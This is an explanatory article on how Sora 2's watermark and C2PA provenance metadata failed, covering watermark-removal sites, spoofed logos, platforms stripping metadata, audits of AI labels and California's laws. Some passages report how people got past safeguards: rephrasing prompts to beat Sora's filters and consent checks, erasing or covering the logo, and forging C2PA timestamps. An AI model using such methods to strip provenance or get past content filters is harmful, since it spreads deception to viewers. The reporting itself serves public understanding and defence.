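# Sora 2 watermark removal tools and the fragility of AI video provenance

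## What OpenAI promised at launch and what happened within a week

Sora 2 was an AI model that turned a written description into a short video with speech and sound effects. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 30 September 2025 with an iPhone app called Sora, which offered an endless feed of these clips, like TikTok's. In its announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI called the model more realistic and more controllable than earlier systems. Clips lasted about ten seconds, and users could put themselves in them, or anyone else who had consented. Although OpenAI at first let people in by invitation only, the app went to the top of Apple's list of free apps and stayed there, according to the journalist Hayden Field in *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (2025).

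Video of this quality raises the question of provenance, or where a piece of media came from and how someone made or changed it. OpenAI relied on three safeguards. The first was a visible watermark, a small logo of a cloud with eyes, which moved around the frame. The second was C2PA metadata, also called Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin attached to the file under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The third was a set of internal search tools for tracing a video back to Sora. OpenAI did not explain how these tools worked, but its description of them suggests fingerprinting, which recognises a file by comparing a compact summary of it with stored summaries of known files. Viewers could see the watermark unaided, but they needed software to read the metadata and had no access to the search tools.

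### The launch promises

OpenAI described the safeguards in two documents on the day of release, and the two differ slightly. In a blog post, *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), it wrote that all outputs carried a visible watermark "at launch", that all Sora videos embedded C2PA metadata, and that its search tools could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", though it gave no figure. It also mentioned "invisible provenance signals", but the only one it named inside the file was the metadata. Metadata is different from an invisible watermark, which is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound that software can read and people do not notice. OpenAI did not promise an invisible watermark for Sora, and adopted the technique only later, for images and audio.

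OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which sets out the model's risks and safety measures, uses narrower wording. In it, OpenAI promised the moving watermark on videos that users download from sora.com or the Sora app, and limited the whole list of provenance tools to its own products. That wording doesn't cover videos that outside developers generate through the API, which lets other software call the model. OpenAI also conceded that provenance has no single solution.

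OpenAI's filters checked prompts, video frames and audio transcripts, and blocked content that broke the rules. But a filter cannot easily tell whether a harmless-looking clip will mislead people once someone posts it on another site with a false caption. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that classifiers miss some deceptive content because so much depends on context, and that the provenance measures were there to reduce the remaining risk.

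The card contains no evidence of how well those measures hold up. Its results table covers six categories of harmful content, including self-harm, violence and extremism. For each, it scores how well the safety system blocked unsafe content (95.1 to 99.7 per cent) and how well it avoided blocking harmless content (94.6 to 99.1 per cent). OpenAI based these scores on thousands of prompts that testers had written to provoke bad output. The table does not show whether the watermark or the metadata survives an attempt to remove it. It also does not cover spoofing, which means adding a false mark of AI origin to a real video. Outside testers probed what OpenAI called product-level safeguards before the release, and one of them may have tried to remove the cloud watermark, but OpenAI reported no such result.

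Siwei Lyu, a researcher quoted in University at Buffalo's *OpenAI's Sora 2 thrills and alarms the internet* (2025), pointed out within two days of the launch that only OpenAI could test its tracing tools, which made it hard for outsiders to judge how well they worked. But anyone with a downloaded clip could try to remove the visible watermark.

### The first week

The first problem was copyright. Within hours of the release, users were making clips of famous cartoon characters, and OpenAI soon announced that it would reverse its policy of using such characters unless the owners objected. Axios reported in *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* that tutorials for removing the watermark had reached YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within the week. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks fake videos on social media, told Axios that some of the removal tools were nearly perfect, especially on very simple videos,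 and that viewers should look for a "spongy block" where the logo had been. Field found that some people used "magic eraser" editing tools and others wrote their own code.

Over the weekend of 4 and 5 October, an AI-generated clip of a woman proposing marriage to a stranger on a subway train went viral on TikTok. One copy, which got almost 5 million likes, had no watermark, but it is not known whether someone had removed one. That Sunday, Bill Peebles, OpenAI's head of Sora, announced new controls over the use of people's likenesses and said the team was working on making the watermark on downloaded videos "clearer and more visible".

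Speaking to reporters at OpenAI's developer conference on Monday 6 October, chief executive Sam Altman said of the watermark, "I also know people are already finding ways to remove it." The same day, the company opened Sora 2 to outside developers through its API. Field understood that videos made through the API would carry no watermark, and Axios soon reported that videos from Sora 2 Pro, the higher-quality version, had none. When reporters asked how OpenAI would build safeguards into the API, Altman gave no specific answer. By these accounts, OpenAI was itself supplying unmarked videos six days after telling the public that all outputs carried the mark.

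On 7 October, *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, published by the technology news site 404 Media, described about half a dozen websites that removed the logo from uploaded Sora 2 videos. A search for "sora watermark" on any social media site led to them. 404 Media tried three, and all three removed the mark seamlessly within seconds. OpenAI did not respond to the site's request for comment.

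404 Media's test was small and concerned only the visible watermark. It tried three websites and judged the results by eye, and did not report checking whether the metadata was still in the files or whether OpenAI could still trace them. But all three sites removed the watermark, which is substantial evidence against the launch promise most useful to an ordinary viewer, that a Sora video would visibly show its origin.

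### Two experts on what the removals meant

Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies manipulated images, told 404 Media that the outcome was predictable. Each time other companies had put visible watermarks on their models' output, someone had released code or a service to remove them within hours. Farid thought OpenAI was reasonably good at using watermarks, content credentials and limits on prompts, but that this would matter little because someone else would eventually release a comparable model with no safeguards. He also wanted to know what OpenAI would do about people who got around its rules, and whether it would ban them.

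Rachel Tobac, who runs the security firm SocialProof Security, said metadata would still identify AI clips posted by people who make little effort to hide their origin, but would not stop someone determined to deceive. She said she had seen tools that defeat the metadata by changing a video's hue and brightness, a claim 404 Media did not test. To show the risk, she produced several realistic videos without a watermark. In one, a child begs their parents for bail money, and in another, a woman tells a local news crew that she is going home because her polling place has closed.

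Tobac called a watermark "the bare minimum". She wanted social media companies to check videos when users upload them, label AI content, and hire large teams to limit the reach of scams. 404 Media wrote that technology companies have historically been bad at moderation on that scale.

If Farid is right, even an unremovable watermark would not solve the problem, because it would appear only on videos from companies that chose to use it. Tobac's proposal partly addresses this, since a platform can examine every upload, whatever model produced it. But unless the file still carries a readable signal, the platform must rely on a detector, software that estimates from the content itself whether AI made a video. Both experts nevertheless held that easy removal was no reason to give up watermarks. That position is consistent enough, since even if determined deceivers remove the mark, viewers can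 still use it to identify clips whose makers left it in place.

Altman did not dispute Farid's premise. At the question session on 6 October he said that OpenAI would not have the only good video model for much longer and that many videos would come with "none of our safeguards". He wanted to use the time before then to make society understand what had changed. The remark often attributed to him, that society will have to adapt to fake videos, appears to come from *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, a podcast interview from the same month published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). When the interviewers asked why OpenAI was using scarce processors for Sora, Altman answered, without mentioning watermarks, that the world would very soon have to contend with models that can "deepfake anyone", that this would mostly be great, and that "there will be some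 adjustment that society has to go through".

Farid heard the clip on the WBUR radio programme *Can we even trust videos anymore?* and replied, "And good luck everybody." As he understood it, the reasoning was that somebody was going to release such a product anyway, so OpenAI might as well be first and make the money. He called this a strange argument. Altman's forecast that other models would lack safeguards was much the same as the one Farid had given 404 Media, but they disagreed about what it excused. The forecast may be a reason to prepare the public, but it hardly justifies OpenAI releasing its own model first and repairing the protections afterwards, which was Farid's complaint.

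### OpenAI's answers up to March 2026

Several organisations asked OpenAI about the watermark in the following months. In October, NewsGuard, which tracks false claims in the news, tested whether Sora would produce videos of such claims and asked OpenAI how easily the watermark could be removed. OpenAI did not answer that question, according to The Decoder's *The long predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2*. NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* includes a statement from OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix, who said that the usage policies forbid misleading others through impersonation, scams or fraud, and that the company acts when it detects misuse.

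In November the American advocacy group Public Citizen (2025) wrote that free online tools could remove the mark in under four minutes, and that this made the provenance controls useless. That conclusion is too strong, because removing the mark does not by itself disable OpenAI's internal search. The group demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2. eWeek's *Watchdog Urges OpenAI to Pull Sora 2 Over Risks* reported that OpenAI had said it was listening to feedback but had not directly answered the demand.

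In December, the Business & Human Rights Centre, which invites companies to respond to public allegations, put to OpenAI the complaint that it was "incredibly easy" to hide a Sora watermark. In its reply, excerpted in the Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits*, OpenAI called for an "ecosystem-wide effort" against deceptive content and listed the same three safeguards. The excerpt does not address the complaint. OpenAI gave WBUR a statement in nearly the same words. Both versions are more cautious than the launch post. OpenAI now claimed watermarks and metadata "on downloaded videos" and described its internal systems only as "designed to determine" whether a video was its own.

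OpenAI revised the launch post on 23 March 2026, under the title *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). It repeated its claims of high accuracy and of C2PA metadata in all Sora videos, but now said that "many outputs" carried the watermark, where it had originally said all did. It promised that videos made from uploaded photographs of people would always have watermarks when shared, but wrote nothing about removal. Of all these public answers, only Altman's remark of 6 October acknowledged that people were removing the mark, and he offered no remedy. The change Peebles had announced would make the logo easier to see, but not necessarily harder to erase.

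### The closing of Sora

On 24 March 2026, one day after that revision, OpenAI announced that it was shutting Sora down. A spokesperson explained to Engadget that the company was focusing its work while "compute demand grows", and that the Sora researchers would go on to simulate the physical world for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Sora had been using a significant amount of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

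Commercial results may have contributed to the closing. Engadget cited estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that new downloads fell by 32 per cent between November and December 2025. AP (2026) mentioned the alarm over deepfakes when it reported the closing, but OpenAI gave neither that nor the failure of the watermark as a reason. The company's closing notices contain no assessment of the watermark, and no separate one from OpenAI has turned up.

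The app and website closed on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's help page, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, gave 24 September as the API's last day. Reports from October imply that the API had closed by then. Gray (2026), in *Sora UK 2026*, described Sora as closed worldwide, and The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* included both the model and the app among the projects OpenAI had dropped. Neither directly confirms that the API went offline on the announced day.

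The model may yet return. In October 2026, OpenAI was in talks to let a start-up adapt Sora for film-makers, according to *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. One of the start-up's founders is Peebles, who had promised the clearer watermark a year earlier. The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, the numerical values set by training.

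## The visible watermark

Because a visible watermark is part of the picture, viewers need no tool to see it, and it stays there when someone reposts the clip on another site. Moving the logo makes it harder to crop out. When OpenAI previewed the first Sora in 2024, the watermark sat in the bottom right corner, as the Mozilla Foundation noted, and anyone could have removed it by cropping one edge of the picture. The Sora 2 logo jumps from place to place. It moved several times in a nine-second clip that Thompson (2025) examined in *Fact Check* for the site Lead Stories. A user who tested Sora downloads concluded in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* that cropping out the moving logo would remove a large part of the video.

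The watermark's movement gives little protection against retouching, because the mark covers only a small part of each frame and software can fill that part in plausibly.

Some people covered the logo. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* described an account that posted fake videos of arrests by ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, with captions wherever Sora's watermark would have appeared. One of these videos had 4 million views. 404 Media attributed the videos to Sora partly from the position of the captions and partly by generating very similar clips itself.

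A logo in the picture also can't protect the sound. OpenAI had meant to prevent screen recording in the app, but Field (2025) found in *I've fallen into Sora's slippery slop* that sound recording still worked, which would make it easy to pass off an imitation of someone's voice as real.

### Videos that never carried the mark

Some Sora 2 videos had no watermark to remove. OpenAI's launch post promised one on "all outputs", but in another release that day the company made an exception for some web users of ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month subscription. *OpenAI made a TikTok for deepfakes* (Field, 2025) quotes the exception: "watermarks may be omitted except when real people are depicted". A spokesperson, Leah Anise, confirmed it to Field the next day and said that it applied on sora.com. The narrower promise in OpenAI's system card, of a moving watermark on videos downloaded from sora.com or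 the app, was therefore also too broad.

The first Sora had a similar exception. TechRadar's review of it, *Sora AI video generation is here*, listed watermark-free downloads among the benefits of the Pro plan, and the reviewer thought nobody could use the videos professionally without that plan. OpenAI may therefore have had a commercial reason to leave the mark off, since a business paying for footage is unlikely to want another company's logo moving across it.

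It is less clear when Pro subscribers to Sora 2 began to receive unmarked files. Roboin Blog's *OpenAI removes watermarks from Sora-generated videos* (2025) dated the change to about 11 October. Users it cited said the mark had disappeared from videos that Pro subscribers made from text, including older ones, but remained on videos made from uploaded images and on those of subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan. The source is a small personal blog that found no announcement from OpenAI, but its account fits the exception that the company had disclosed on the first day.

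Roboin Blog reported that videos made through the API had also carried no visible watermark for some time, which agrees with what Field had understood at the developer conference. OpenAI's developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*, explains how to create, extend, edit and download videos but does not mention a visible watermark. According to the guide, the API refused to generate real people or copyrighted characters and rejected input images that contained human faces. These rules made impersonation harder, but developers could still generate a fictional police officer or protester.

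API videos could also be longer than the ten-second clips the app produced at launch. By the time OpenAI closed the service, developers could generate 20 seconds of video at once and extend a clip to two minutes. According to the guide, the API shut down on 24 September 2026, as OpenAI had announced. Developers could therefore keep making Sora videos, apparently without a visible mark, for five months after the app closed.

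In its revised post of March 2026, OpenAI changed "all outputs" to "many outputs". The new wording was more accurate, but it would have been just as accurate at launch, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI had started marking fewer videos. OpenAI also disclosed that the moving watermark now included the video creator's name. This might deter someone from posting a deceptive clip under their own account, although anyone who erases the logo can presumably erase the name too.

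### The watermark as a backstop

Missing watermarks would matter less if Sora had refused to make deceptive videos. NewsGuard tested whether it would on 14 October 2025. Two analysts took the 20 most recent false claims from the organisation's database, all spreading between 24 September and 10 October. They left out six claims about named public officials because OpenAI's stated policy was to decline videos of public figures. They entered each remaining claim as a plain statement and, if Sora refused, tried up to two other phrasings.

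Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them at the first attempt. Most looked like news broadcasts, with an invented anchor reading the false claim. Five of the claims came from Russian influence operations, and Sora made videos for all five, including three about fraud in Moldova's election. NewsGuard judged some of the videos more convincing than the material that originally spread the claims. For example, Sora's version of a false story about a toddler detained by immigration officers looked more realistic than the blurred picture that had accompanied the story.

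The analysts then uploaded a Sora video to one free online tool, which removed the watermark in about four minutes. It left slight blurring where the logo had been, which NewsGuard thought an unsuspecting viewer could overlook. Sora usually took less than five minutes to make a clip, so someone with no editing skill could turn a false claim into an unmarked video in under ten minutes if Sora accepted the first prompt.

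The 80 per cent success rate is not an estimate of how often Sora deceived people in ordinary use, because the analysts tested only twenty claims and were trying to get past the filters. The result is also consistent with the high scores that OpenAI published for its filters. Those scores covered six categories of content but not false news, which can break few rules about what a picture may contain when it shows only a newsreader calmly describing an invented event.

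After the filters had let a video like that through, viewers could still tell from the watermark that it was AI-generated, unless someone had removed the watermark.

OpenAI repaired some of its filters. On 10 October, NewsGuard got Sora to produce a lookalike of the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky by describing him instead of naming him, but the same request failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October. *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that Reality Defender, a company that identifies deepfakes, also got past Sora's consent checks within 24 hours for every well-known person it tried. According to the same article, OpenAI replied that the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system" and that it was continually strengthening Sora. Repairs like these apply to future requests and don't affect videos that people have already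 downloaded.

### Viewers who missed the logo

Sora videos fooled many people even with the watermark intact. NewsGuard found three that had spread in early October as supposed evidence that police had detained and pepper-sprayed protesters from Antifa, a loose far-left movement. All three circulated with the Sora logo showing, and they drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok. Wilkins's *Trump Supporters Are Using OpenAI’s Sora to Generate AI Videos* cites figures from the technology site Gizmodo for a clip of a national guardsman spraying a protester, which had over 40 million views on Instagram and nearly 1.5 million likes. Most commenters seemed not to have noticed the logo, and one praised the clip as a "feel good video".

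Sora refused to illustrate four claims for NewsGuard, including one that the National Guard had pepper-sprayed left-leaning protesters. OpenAI may have tightened its filter after the clips went viral, but NewsGuard could not tell why Sora accepted some claims and rejected others.

The design of the watermark explains part of the failure. Malashenko (2025) observed in *Fact Check* that the logo appeared only after a few seconds in a clip of a protester chanting "No queso! No cheese!", which a user posted on X as real on 7 October. Anyone who scrolled on sooner would have missed it. The logo was also small. Field, who covers AI, at first missed it in a screen recording of a Sora video. Viewers who did see the logo had to know what it meant. Pixel Envy's *On A.I. Video Watermarks* argued that companies should make their marks bigger and have them state in words that AI generated the video. OpenAI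 later added the creator's name, but this does not tell viewers that the video is AI-generated.

A larger label would probably help, but it might not be enough. In the clip that Thompson checked, a soldier who calls himself Sergeant Pepper sprays a shouting protester. The logo was prominent, but Lead Stories still saw a need to publish a correction. Transformer's *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing* described a video in which an invented protester confesses to an act of violence. The video carried AI labels, yet people who shared it believed it was real. Some viewers may accept such a video because it confirms what they already think, and others may enjoy it without caring whether it happened.

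None of these reports measured how many viewers were deceived. View counts are a poor substitute, since a view may last only a second, and commenters are not a representative sample of viewers. But the comments do show that many people on several platforms did not realize the videos were AI-generated, despite the logo.

Reposting can weaken the warning further. Myth Detector's *Circulating Video Collage of Police-Protester Clashes Includes AI-Generated Footage* examined a compilation that a Facebook user posted on 10 October, during protests in Georgia, to show how American police treat "radical liberals". Three of its 13 clips came from Sora, and on close inspection the fact-checkers found a logo on only one of them. The other ten were genuine, though one dated from 2020. A viewer who noticed that logo could not have told from it that two other clips were fake, and might have wrongly dismissed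 the genuine clips.

Still, the intact logo helped people who looked for it. Lead Stories used it to identify the source in both of its checks. Many people who posted deceptive videos did not bother to remove it. NBC News reviewed fake videos of Ukrainian soldiers and found a small Sora logo in at least half, according to Scroll.media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes*. In some of these, the uploader had partly hidden the logo, and in others text covered it. This supports Farid and Tobac's case for keeping watermarks.

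### False logos on real videos

Anyone who can copy the Sora logo can put it on a video that Sora did not make. This is called spoofing, and it works because a visible logo doesn't prove who added it. By 11 October 2025 people had released tools for adding the watermark to ordinary videos, and Roboin Blog warned that these could make genuine footage look fake. The technology site Lifehacker also reported Sora logos added to real clips.

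A false logo can help people discredit real footage that embarrasses them. RMIT University's *The Repost #07* (2025) quoted Nicole Shackleton, a law lecturer, as saying that people filmed committing a crime, harassing someone or making racist remarks can now allege that AI produced the recording. Legal scholars call this advantage the "liar's dividend", which grows as the public learns more about fakes and doubts real evidence more readily. The tactic predates Sora 2. RMIT University gave the example of Tesla's lawyers, who tried to dismiss real videos of the chief executive's exaggerated claims as possible deepfakes.

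Someone who claims that real footage of them is AI-generated has only their word without a logo to support it. A copy with a Sora watermark looks like proof, and it is most likely to persuade viewers who have learned to check for the mark. Producing the original, unmarked recording may not settle the argument, because the removal of Sora watermarks is well known and the person accused can say that someone removed this one.

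The evidence that this could happen with Sora logos is stronger than the evidence that it has. The reports show that the tools and the altered clips existed, but they do not identify anyone who escaped blame by using one. Transformer described a related case that did not involve a logo. In a radio recording, military leaders appear to call for attacks on civilians. Detection tools suggested that the recording might be authentic, but they are less reliable with less common languages and unfamiliar formats, so people could still dismiss it as AI-generated.

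Spoofing also limits what a fact-checker can conclude from the mark. Thompson relied on the logo and on other Sora videos posted by the same TikTok account, although it posted real ones too. Malashenko had stronger evidence, because the "No queso" clip also showed faceless soldiers and a street sign with meaningless lettering. Those errors would have pointed to AI even if someone had added the logo afterwards.

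## The signed C2PA metadata and the platforms that dropped it

The main advantage of C2PA metadata over the visible watermark is that nobody can fake OpenAI's digital signature without the secret key that produces it, whereas people have faked the Sora logo. Its main weakness is that the record is attached to the file and is not part of the picture, so anyone can discard it, and a website can drop it while processing an upload.

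### How the signature works

According to C2PA's explainer, the software that makes a video first writes a record of its origin, which can include the tool, the date and whether AI was involved. The software then binds this record to the video with a hash, a short string of digits computed from the file's contents. One common method, SHA-256, always produces a 256-bit hash, which changes completely if a single pixel changes. Finally, the software signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds, and usually embeds the signed record in the file.

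To check the video, other software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. The two differ if someone has edited the video. The software then uses the signer's public key, which anyone may have, to confirm that the matching private key made the signature. This check fails if someone has rewritten the record, for example to name a camera instead of Sora. The software also checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

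A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not guarantee that the record is true. This is good enough for Sora, because OpenAI has little reason to falsely label its own videos as AI-generated.

If someone has deleted a video's C2PA metadata, the checking software has no hash to compare and no signature to test, so it can report only that the file has no credentials. It would report the same for genuine footage from an old phone. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove the metadata. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, calls it "removable by design", because many tools drop metadata for legitimate reasons and forcing them to keep it could harm compatibility and users' control.

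*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) distinguishes digital signatures, which should break when someone alters a document, from AI watermarks, which should survive alteration. A signature therefore suits a broadcaster that wants to keep the signed record to prove its footage is genuine, but someone passing off a Sora clip as real wants to remove that record.

The Adobe-founded Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the C2PA standard, agrees with critics in *Durable Content Credentials* that signed metadata alone may not be enough. C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the record elsewhere and find it again through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. OpenAI offered Sora's viewers no such lookup.

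### When a missing record would be suspicious

IPTC hopes that viewers will eventually treat a missing record as a warning. Susser and colleagues explain that this would require real footage to carry records too, and websites everywhere to preserve them.

Suppose every AI video in circulation has lost its C2PA record, and a share *r* of real videos still has one. A missing record then multiplies the odds that a video is AI-generated by 1/(1 − *r*). If 1 per cent of real videos have records, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.01, so a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing record. If 95 per cent have them, the factor is 20. But a platform that strips the record from every upload reduces *r* to zero for its own viewers, however many cameras sign their footage.

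C2PA is more cautious than IPTC. In its explainer, it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and says it does not intend to create two tiers of media. This caution is reasonable because even if 95 per cent of real videos had credentials, the other 5 per cent would look suspicious. These would probably include recordings from older phones and from people who had removed the data for their own safety.

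If all media carried provenance records, a forged record would also be more valuable. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the C2PA specification, describes an AI image that Adam Horshack signed using a Nikon camera. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional for privacy reasons.

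The researchers found other ways to mislead a checker. They replaced the timestamp on a signed image without being detected, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. They also changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, because the specification lets manufacturers leave some parts of a file unprotected. Unaltered files can also fail. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial of C2PA passed verification in January 2025 but not a year later.

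Golaszewski and colleagues concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. They wrote that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification included some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. Most of these flaws let a false or misdated record pass as valid, while Sora had the simpler problem that its records disappeared.

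### One clip on eight platforms

In late October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported what happened to a Sora video posted to eight platforms using the default settings for a new post. Before posting it, the newspaper confirmed that the file contained C2PA metadata, including the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". It sought comment from companies including Google, Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, X, LinkedIn and Pinterest.

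All eight platforms removed the record, and none gave users another way to inspect it. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the clip's origin. Its notice, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI and appeared inside the description, where only people who clicked through would see it.

One clip cannot show how often each platform fails, and the result might have been different if the uploader had disclosed that the video was AI-generated. But the Post tested the most important case, an uploader who discloses nothing. Posting the video was enough to lose the metadata without a removal tool, so someone who had never heard of C2PA would have lost it too.

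TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use the standard to label AI video, so they broke a specific commitment by failing to do so. Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard. Google spokesperson Christa Muldoon told the Post that adoption would take time.

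Andrew Jenks, who chairs that coalition, replied that users must have access to information about how content was made, including the tools involved, and that the industry "must continue evolving our approaches". He did not dispute the result. The Post had called the metadata "tamperproof", but C2PA claims only that it is tamper-evident, and a checker cannot find evidence of tampering if it receives no record.

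### Did every Sora video have the metadata?

OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement that all Sora videos had C2PA metadata. The Post found the metadata in its own clip but reported that videos made through the API had none, which would mean the platforms had no metadata to preserve in those videos.

One user of Sora's website checked videos with C2PA's tools and found metadata on those that a Pro subscriber had downloaded without the visible watermark, but none on those with it. The user quoted the original wording of OpenAI's launch post, so the test probably took place before the company revised the post in March 2026.

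The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* suggests one explanation, based on a later test of two ways to save a Sora video. Sora's own download button kept the metadata, including a credential dated 24 January, but right-clicking on the video and choosing "Save as" produced a file without any. When asked about a video that did contain the credential, ChatGPT answered that there was none.

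The first user may therefore have saved the watermarked videos in a way that lost the record. OpenAI's software may also have dropped the record when it drew the logo, or the company may have changed its system between the tests. The Post did not report whether its clip had a visible logo, so its result fits any of these explanations.

The API was an official way to obtain Sora videos, and according to the Post, its output had no metadata. This contradicts the word "all" in the launch post, though not the narrower wording of the system card. The files saved by right-clicking are a less serious exception, since OpenAI could argue that it never meant people to save videos that way. Still, anyone who wanted a copy without the metadata could get one from OpenAI's own website in two clicks.

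### Two audits of AI labels

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published a larger audit in October 2025. Over three weeks, it posted 516 AI-generated images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best with images, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

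Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, but labelling still depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload.

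IPTC's account of the second audit explains much of the unevenness. Google and OpenAI put their AI declarations in C2PA records, but in different versions of the format. Although Meta helps steer C2PA, it used an older, simpler metadata field. LinkedIn read the C2PA records but not Meta's field. Pinterest read Meta's field and OpenAI's records but not Google's more complex ones. The two best platforms thus each missed one of the three companies' declarations, which would account for their scores of about two-thirds. Instagram apparently looked only for the older field.

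LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of the OpenAI content in IPTC's sample. Five months earlier, LinkedIn and Pinterest had shown no warning on the Post's Sora clip. IPTC does not give the number of Sora videos in the sample, but this is an improvement, and it shows that platforms could read OpenAI's records when they chose to.

A platform can read a video's metadata during upload, add a label, and then strip the metadata from the file. If another user downloads that copy and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has no metadata to read. The audits measured labels, so they do not show how many platforms had stopped stripping metadata.

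The labels may also mislead viewers when platforms apply them so unevenly. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned in Indicator's second audit of "unexpected consequences on online trust". One plausible consequence is that viewers who get used to seeing labels will mistake an unlabelled fake for real footage.

In July 2026, IPTC wrote that TikTok automatically labelled uploads whose metadata declared them AI-generated, and that LinkedIn displayed a "cr" symbol on images and videos with valid credentials. TikTok's score in March suggests that its system had been less reliable than IPTC described. Part of the shortfall may have occurred because Meta's files had no C2PA records.

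### OpenAI's seat on the steering committee

OpenAI also sits on C2PA's steering committee. In *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is*, an article for The Verge, Weatherbed wrote that the company seemed to be using its membership as a "token cover" while largely ignoring the commitments that came with it. Weatherbed had covered the standard's promoters for three years, but it took her weeks to realise that Sora videos contained C2PA metadata. None of the reposted Sora videos she had seen on X, Instagram or TikTok had an AI label. One TikTok clip, of a man catching a baby that falls from a window, had almost two million views and what looked like a blurred Sora watermark, and thousands of commenters were arguing over whether it was real.

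OpenAI referred The Verge to its blog posts and a help page. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity and is one of the C2PA standard's main advocates, spoke of "meaningful progress across the industry". He was more candid with Indicator, saying that display on platforms was "inconsistent" and that some platforms read C2PA data only for internal use. He expected more platforms to display it in the coming months, and the March audit partly confirmed this. Neither of his statements defended OpenAI's conduct.

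The charge is only partly fair. OpenAI did attach the metadata to some Sora downloads, and it did not control what YouTube or Instagram did with them. The Post's test suggests the complaint applies at least as well to Google, Meta and Microsoft, which helped steer the standard while their platforms deleted the metadata. But OpenAI was responsible for its own API and for telling the public that every video had metadata, and these two facts support Weatherbed's case better than the missing labels do.

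Ben Colman, who runs Reality Defender, told Weatherbed that C2PA was "a fine solution" but not on its own. He thought platforms, not ordinary viewers, should do the checking. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) quoted Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation, who similarly said the social media companies should have been prepared.

### California's duties on platforms

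David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that its second audit confirmed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to read and preserve provenance data. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the original rules on 13 October 2025, the week before the Post published its test. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 853* (2025), they cover social media, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users.

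Newsom signed a revised version on 30 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a platform must detect provenance data and show users clearly whether the data identifies content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or captured by a camera. The platform must also name the AI system or device where that applies, and let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or by downloading it. It must not knowingly strip the data from uploads, "to the extent technically feasible", and the revision extended this ban to copies that users download. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

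Under these rules, YouTube's notice on the Post's clip would probably have been inadequate because it did not name Sora. The other seven platforms would have had to show a notice, and all eight would have needed a technical justification for removing the record.

The rules depend on the record reaching the platform, which has nothing to detect or preserve if the uploader deletes it first. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, summarises one of the new protections as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark", but the ban in AB 2713 applies to platforms, not the people who post videos. The ban also covers only data that follows widely adopted technical standards, which seems to exclude a logo drawn over the picture.

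California addresses users' removal of provenance data by regulating the companies that make the generators. Since 2 August 2026, the largest of these companies have had to put a hidden disclosure in their images, video and audio that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. A law Newsom signed on 30 September extended the duty to smaller companies, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). Ordinary C2PA metadata would hardly meet that standard by itself, given how easily Sora's was lost.

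From 2028, new camera models for sale in California, including phones, will also have to embed a hidden record of the device and the time of recording by default, where this is technically feasible. This should gradually raise the share of real footage with a record, making a missing record more informative, but it will not affect the cameras and phones people already own.

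## Identifying Sora videos without the watermark or metadata

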